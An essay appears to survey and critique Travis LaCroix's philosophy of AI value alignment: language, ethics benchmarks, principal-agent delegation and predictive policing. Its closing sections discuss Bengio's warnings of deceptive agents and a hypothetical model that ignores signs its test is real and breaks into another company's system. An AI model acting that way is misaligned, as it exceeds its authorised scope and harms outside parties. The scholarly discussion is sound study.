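LaCroix brought his work on language and AI together in a claim he first posted in July 2022, in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In the published version, LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. By "robust" he means alignment that holds in complex environments, between agents with complex incentives. The argument runs roughly as follows:

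1. Aligning values is a kind of coordination problem.
2. Simple signals can align simple values, but robust alignment needs a communication system as rich as natural language.
3. Misalignment in AI arises largely because one party knows something the other doesn't, and a fixed objective function is too rigid to make up for this.
4. Robust alignment between humans and AI systems therefore requires language.

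The first premise covers only part of the problem, since people and organisations can also have opposed interests. LaCroix's work on competing agents found that communication needs some common interest to get started. If alignment in turn needs communication, the two must develop together. They can do so where interests overlap, but language alone won't align parties whose interests are opposed.

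Experiments with language models give mixed support. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of models assigned cooperative or selfish personalities played several games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, selfish pairs cooperated more when they could exchange messages in natural language, while numerical signals had no such effect. But natural language reduced cooperation between a selfish and a cooperative model. In the paper's October 2026 version, one model, Mistral Large, followed its assigned personality almost regardless of the channel, with two exceptions.

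LaCroix supports the second premise mainly with the example of human beings. Parents can't fully control their children, who become as intelligent as they are, yet parents pass on subtle norms to them, largely by talking. Language also lets people state goals as precisely as they like and keep track of the reputations of people they have never met. LaCroix credits much of this precision to compositionality, the property he had told machine-learning researchers not to aim for. The two positions are compatible, since compositionality could be a by-product of evolution and still be very useful.

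This evidence shows that language helps, but not that it is necessary. LaCroix thinks that language evolved partly to meet the demands of cooperation, so some demanding cooperation probably came before language. He also accepts, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that people with enough common ground can commit to a joint task without complex language. He cites the close link between children's language and their theory of mind, although in his work on autism he questions whether the usual tests measure theory of mind at all.

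The premise also risks becoming true by definition. LaCroix gives no independent test of when values or environments are complex enough to require language, so he could dismiss any success achieved without language as the alignment of simple values.

The third premise is more persuasive about objective functions than about language. An image classifier's loss function measures how far its answers are from the correct labels, but carries no information about why anyone wants the images labelled. LaCroix compares the rigidity of such functions with that of early symbolic AI, whose programmers tried to write down explicit rules. He and Bengio had presented deep learning as the way to avoid such rules, but he now finds the same fault in its objectives.

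But a system can also learn about people's values without being told, by inferring their preferences from what they do or from which of two answers they choose. LaCroix could fairly reply that behaviour is ambiguous. Someone who skips dessert may be dieting, full or late for a train, and the easiest way to find out is to ask. This supports his weaker fallback claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

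Whether today's language models meet his condition depends on what counts as linguistic communication. They can follow instructions they have never seen before, ask what a user means and discuss the meanings of words, so in their behaviour they largely meet it. Sceptics object that they produce text without meaning anything by it or being answerable for it. A more practical gap for alignment is that a user's words can change what a model does in a conversation, but not the objective its developers trained it on. Developers can narrow this gap by writing principles in ordinary language and training models to follow them. Even then, a fluent model can use language to manipulate people. LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, so none of this refutes him.

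His claim has harsher consequences for systems that don't use language, such as those that score loan applicants. Durham University, in its summary of the paper, calls the requirement a "significantly burdensome lower bound" on the possibility of aligning values. If LaCroix is right, engineers can align such a system only with simple values, however much they improve its objective function.

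## Value alignment as a problem of delegation

Before LaCroix argued that alignment needs language, he asked how to tell whether a machine behaves ethically. Many researchers tested this with moral dilemmas, above all the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push, although both acts kill one person to save five. Self-driving cars made such dilemmas look practical, since a car that can't stop in time might have to hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

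Edmond Awad and colleagues put such choices to the public in the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that had gathered nearly 40 million decisions by 2018. On average, players spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Awad said the project was purely descriptive, but a month after publishing the results, he and two co-authors joined others in proposing that machines make ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes.

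In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects that such a test measures agreement with average opinion, and so uses survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. He also thinks researchers misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a paper about abortion. Philosophers vary the details of such a case to find out which ones change people's judgement, then look for a principle that would explain the change. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm usually outweighs the duty to help. LaCroix concludes that dilemmas have "no right answer by design".

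That is too strong, because a dilemma is hard when plausible principles conflict, and one of them may still be correct. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers ever established, say, that utilitarianism is true. His point about proxies holds either way. He also accepts that average opinion may be the best standard available if there are no moral facts, but then researchers should say that they are measuring social acceptability.

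In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022, published in a journal in 2025), LaCroix and Luccioni extend the objection to every benchmark for ethics. A benchmark needs correct answers, so whoever builds one for ethics assumes that moral claims are objectively true or false and that we can know which. Philosophers dispute this. Emotivists, for example, hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they add that even if moral facts exist, a system in the real world will keep encountering rare situations that its training data don't cover. A chess program that encounters an unfamiliar position can only lose the game, but a self-driving car can kill someone, as one did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 when it hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the road. Its software had switched between classifying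 her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers.

These arguments don't show that measurement is impossible. Every test misses some rare situations, but a driving test is still informative. A benchmark could keep to cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a system will help a user poison someone. The more useful part of the paper is its proposal that researchers stop calling models "ethical" and instead state that model M aligns with values V in context C. Once researchers specify V, a test can have right answers. The Moral Machine data, for instance, would fairly measure agreement with the people who played the game. Carmakers might choose a different V, because buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers.

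### What the principal cannot see

LaCroix built his own account of alignment around the question of whose values count. He took its framework from the principal-agent problem, the economists' name for what can go wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Their interests may differ, but this alone need not cause trouble. Suppose a firm wants a sales representative to make an extra effort, which costs the representative the equivalent of 10 dollars and raises the chance of a sale from 50 to 80 per cent. If the firm can observe and prove the effort, it can simply pay 10 dollars for it. If it sees only whether a sale happens, it must offer a bonus b large enough to make the effort worthwhile:

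$$0.8b-10\ge 0.5b$$

The bonus must then be at least 33.33 dollars, and the firm pays 26.67 dollars on average for effort that costs 10 dollars. The conflict of interest is the same in both cases, so the extra expense comes entirely from what the firm can't see. Delegation can also fail when both people want the same thing. A passenger and a taxi driver may both want the fastest route and still end up in traffic, because only the passenger knows that a bridge is closed.

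In *Relative Principals*, his 2026 conference paper, LaCroix takes three kinds of information asymmetry from economics and gives each a counterpart in AI.

| Asymmetry | A car owner and a mechanic | A person and an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | Before choosing a garage, the owner can't tell how good the mechanic is | People adopt a system without understanding its workings or its training data |
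| Moral hazard | The owner can't watch the repair | People can't fully observe how the system learns and operates, so it may surprise them in new conditions |
| Non-verifiability | The owner knows the repair was bad but can't prove it in court | People can't check whether the system's output really achieves the goal |

LaCroix introduced the structural definition of the value alignment problem in his 2025 textbook. He defines it as a class of problems that can arise when a human (the principal) delegates a task to an AI system. They can arise whenever the system's objective function differs from what the principal wants, or whenever there is an information asymmetry between the principal and the system. The definition doesn't require the system to be especially intelligent, so even a spam filter can have an alignment problem.

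### Predictive policing on three axes

LaCroix sorts the sources of misalignment along three "axes", which he calls objectives, information and principals. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. His main example, software for directing police patrols, is misaligned along all three.

The problem on the objectives axis is that the police want less crime, but developers train the software on past arrests because nobody can observe future crime. Arrests depend partly on where officers patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but the police have always sent 60 of their 100 patrols to one and 40 to the other. If each patrol makes one arrest, the first neighbourhood appears to have 50 per cent more crime. A department that divides its next patrols in proportion to arrests will send 60 and 40 again, so the mistake will never show up in the data. If it sends more than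 60 patrols to the first neighbourhood, the gap will widen. LaCroix quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls predictive policing a "crime production algorithm".

The information axis concerns who could discover this. The arrest records don't show how far they depend on earlier patrols, and residents usually can't inspect the data or the software. On the principals axis, the software company and the police are what LaCroix calls shareholders, meaning everyone who builds, deploys, regulates, uses or profits from a system. Residents who only live with the results are stakeholders. Software that predicts arrests perfectly might satisfy the company while harming the residents, who have the least power to correct it.

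Fixing a problem on one axis can create problems on another. If the city consults residents, they may ask for fewer wrongful stops and faster emergency responses as well as less crime, and developers will find it harder to combine these goals in one objective function. A more complex function may in turn need more data and a model that fewer people understand.

On his research page, LaCroix claims that every problem in machine ethics except deliberate misuse is a problem of value alignment. His own third axis makes this exception hard to defend, because end users count as shareholders. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing letters, the system serves a shareholder at the expense of the fraudster's victims.

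### Aligned for whom?

A system can suit the police and harm residents, so nobody can say whether it is aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix infers that alignment is always relative and a matter of degree, and that talk of "solving" it is a category mistake. Aligning AI with "the values of humanity" doesn't avoid this problem, because the larger a group is, the fewer values all its members share. Even if each person had a 99 per cent chance of holding a given value, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 people all held it would be about 1 in 23,000. The values that everyone does share are abstract ones like "fairness", which are too vague to train a system on.

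From this he derives a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, as people deploy them more widely and as those affected become more diverse. Such growth makes systems harder to inspect and brings in people whose values conflict. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow, well-specified goal and few direct stakeholders. The contrast is fair, but generality can also help. A general language model can take in an exception that a user explains, and LaCroix himself holds that robust alignment requires language.

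The hypothesis is also difficult to test if he is right that, for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment even in principle. He argues that anyone who could measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal could use that measurement to design a better proxy. But a measurement can reveal the gap and still be too slow or expensive to use in training. In 2016, for example, Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests clustered in a few neighbourhoods, and predictive software would have sent the police back to those neighbourhoods.

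LaCroix thinks perfect alignment is impossible, so he asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. He assigns these decisions to institutions. Regulators and liability law can limit which objectives companies pursue. Audits and mandatory incident reports can spread information, while public consultation and representation can give stakeholders a say. For predictive policing, a city might bar the use of arrests as a measure of crime, hire outside auditors and let residents contest the results.

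Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from the same disagreement about values but puts more trust in procedure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than for the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling 2025), published in *Philosophical Studies*, develops this into the view that AI systems should align with whatever principles a fair process produces, because the systems' operation must be justifiable to the people they affect.

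LaCroix replies that a fair procedure would deal with only one axis. Even if everyone accepted how a city chose its policing goals, the software could still use a bad proxy or be impossible to inspect. He also doubts that real procedures can be fully fair, since some participants have more power and expertise than others. He is right that a fair procedure is not enough, but Gabriel and Keeling were asking which values to encode, and they did not expect agreement on those values to ensure that engineers would encode them successfully. LaCroix also needs to answer their question, because his institutions must decide whose interests prevail when interests conflict, and the three axes don't provide a way to decide.

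### Nyrup's objections

Declan Humphreys (2026) reviewed the textbook in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in March, and Nyrup's review followed in June. Nyrup finds the objectives axis convincing and credits LaCroix with the powerful insight that many problems in AI ethics arise from the same conditions of delegation. He has three objections to the rest. LaCroix's April conference paper predates Nyrup's review but is relevant to all three.

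Nyrup doubts the information axis because a mechanic knows how hard he worked, whereas an AI system may have no usable knowledge of its own behaviour. LaCroix's paper partly avoids this problem by counting a system's unobservable workings as moral hazard whether or not the system knows anything. The term then still applies, but much of the economics doesn't, because it is largely about getting better-informed agents to reveal or act on what they know. The paper does better when it describes power as an information asymmetry between people. The economic model fits well when a company knows how its software works and residents don't, but the better-informed party is then the company, not the AI system.

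Nyrup also asks how delegation can explain harm to people who delegated nothing. He imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her exclusion from any delegation seems to be part of the injustice. In the conference paper, LaCroix allows anyone affected by a system to count as a principal, which restates the difficulty. Delegation can partly explain the harm in policing, since citizens delegate authority to the government, which delegates to the police, who delegate to software, but no such chain starts with the child.

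Finally, Nyrup would keep the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treat it as one part of a larger class. LaCroix's paper gives a good reason to study the whole class, since a system with a perfect objective can still fail its principals, but this doesn't show that "alignment" is the right name for the class. LaCroix's work with Mallory and Luccioni strengthens the objection. They complain that "alignment" implies moral harmony when engineers mean something much narrower, and say that "software bug" or "design defect" would sometimes do. They also argue that scare quotes don't excuse misleading words, although LaCroix relies on them when he writes about a system's "values".

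### Concentrated power and superintelligence

LaCroix calls value alignment one of the most pressing issues in AI ethics. He bases this on a concern about power and, as Nyrup points out, not on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. As models grow, the expertise and computing resources needed to understand them concentrate in a few institutions, which LaCroix argues makes it harder for the people affected to contest those institutions' decisions. He expects the most serious misalignment where stakeholders and shareholders are different people.

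In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that fear of superintelligence comes partly from language. Words such as "agent" and "reasoning" lead people to imagine capacities that the systems lack. This feeds both hype and panic, which in their view help to attract capital. For example, the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting left open whether a neural network really reasons, but its title said that the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and his colleagues would instead describe an "agent" as a model in a control loop with memory and tools, and "superintelligence" as a "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory". They follow the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 told programmers to stop giving programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a program G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

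Yoshua Bengio, LaCroix's former supervisor and co-author, considers the danger real. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues warn of risks ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control. They argue that training could produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and they propose building systems that explain the world without acting in it. The charge that panic serves capital doesn't fit Bengio well, since he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to do this work, and the charge wouldn't refute his argument even if it did fit.

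A system can also be dangerous whatever it is called. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that it is in a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. The model disregards signs that its surroundings are real, continues its task and breaks into another company's system. It could do this even if it were called G0034, and without any of the deception that Bengio fears.

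LaCroix's axes describe much of this imagined case. The testers don't know about the connection and the model has false instructions, and both are failures of information. The owners of the outside system are stakeholders with no say in the test. The model's recklessness is harder to place on these axes. LaCroix writes that artificial agents have no inherent values, only objective functions that people give them, so misalignment comes from faults in those functions or from missing information. This is plausible if it means that a system has no aims before training, but it doesn't follow that training gives the system exactly the aim in its objective function.

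A 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows the difference. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The objective function had correctly rewarded the coin throughout, but the agent had learned to go right. LaCroix puts failures in unfamiliar conditions on the information axis, because developers can't see what a system has learned. Their ignorance explains why nobody caught the problem beforehand, but the agent ran past the coin because of a tendency that nobody had chosen and that wasn't in the objective function. A theory of delegation can account for such tendencies, since employers face something similar when a new employee brings habits from an old job. LaCroix's definition would have to include what the system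 has learned as well as what its developers trained it to optimise.
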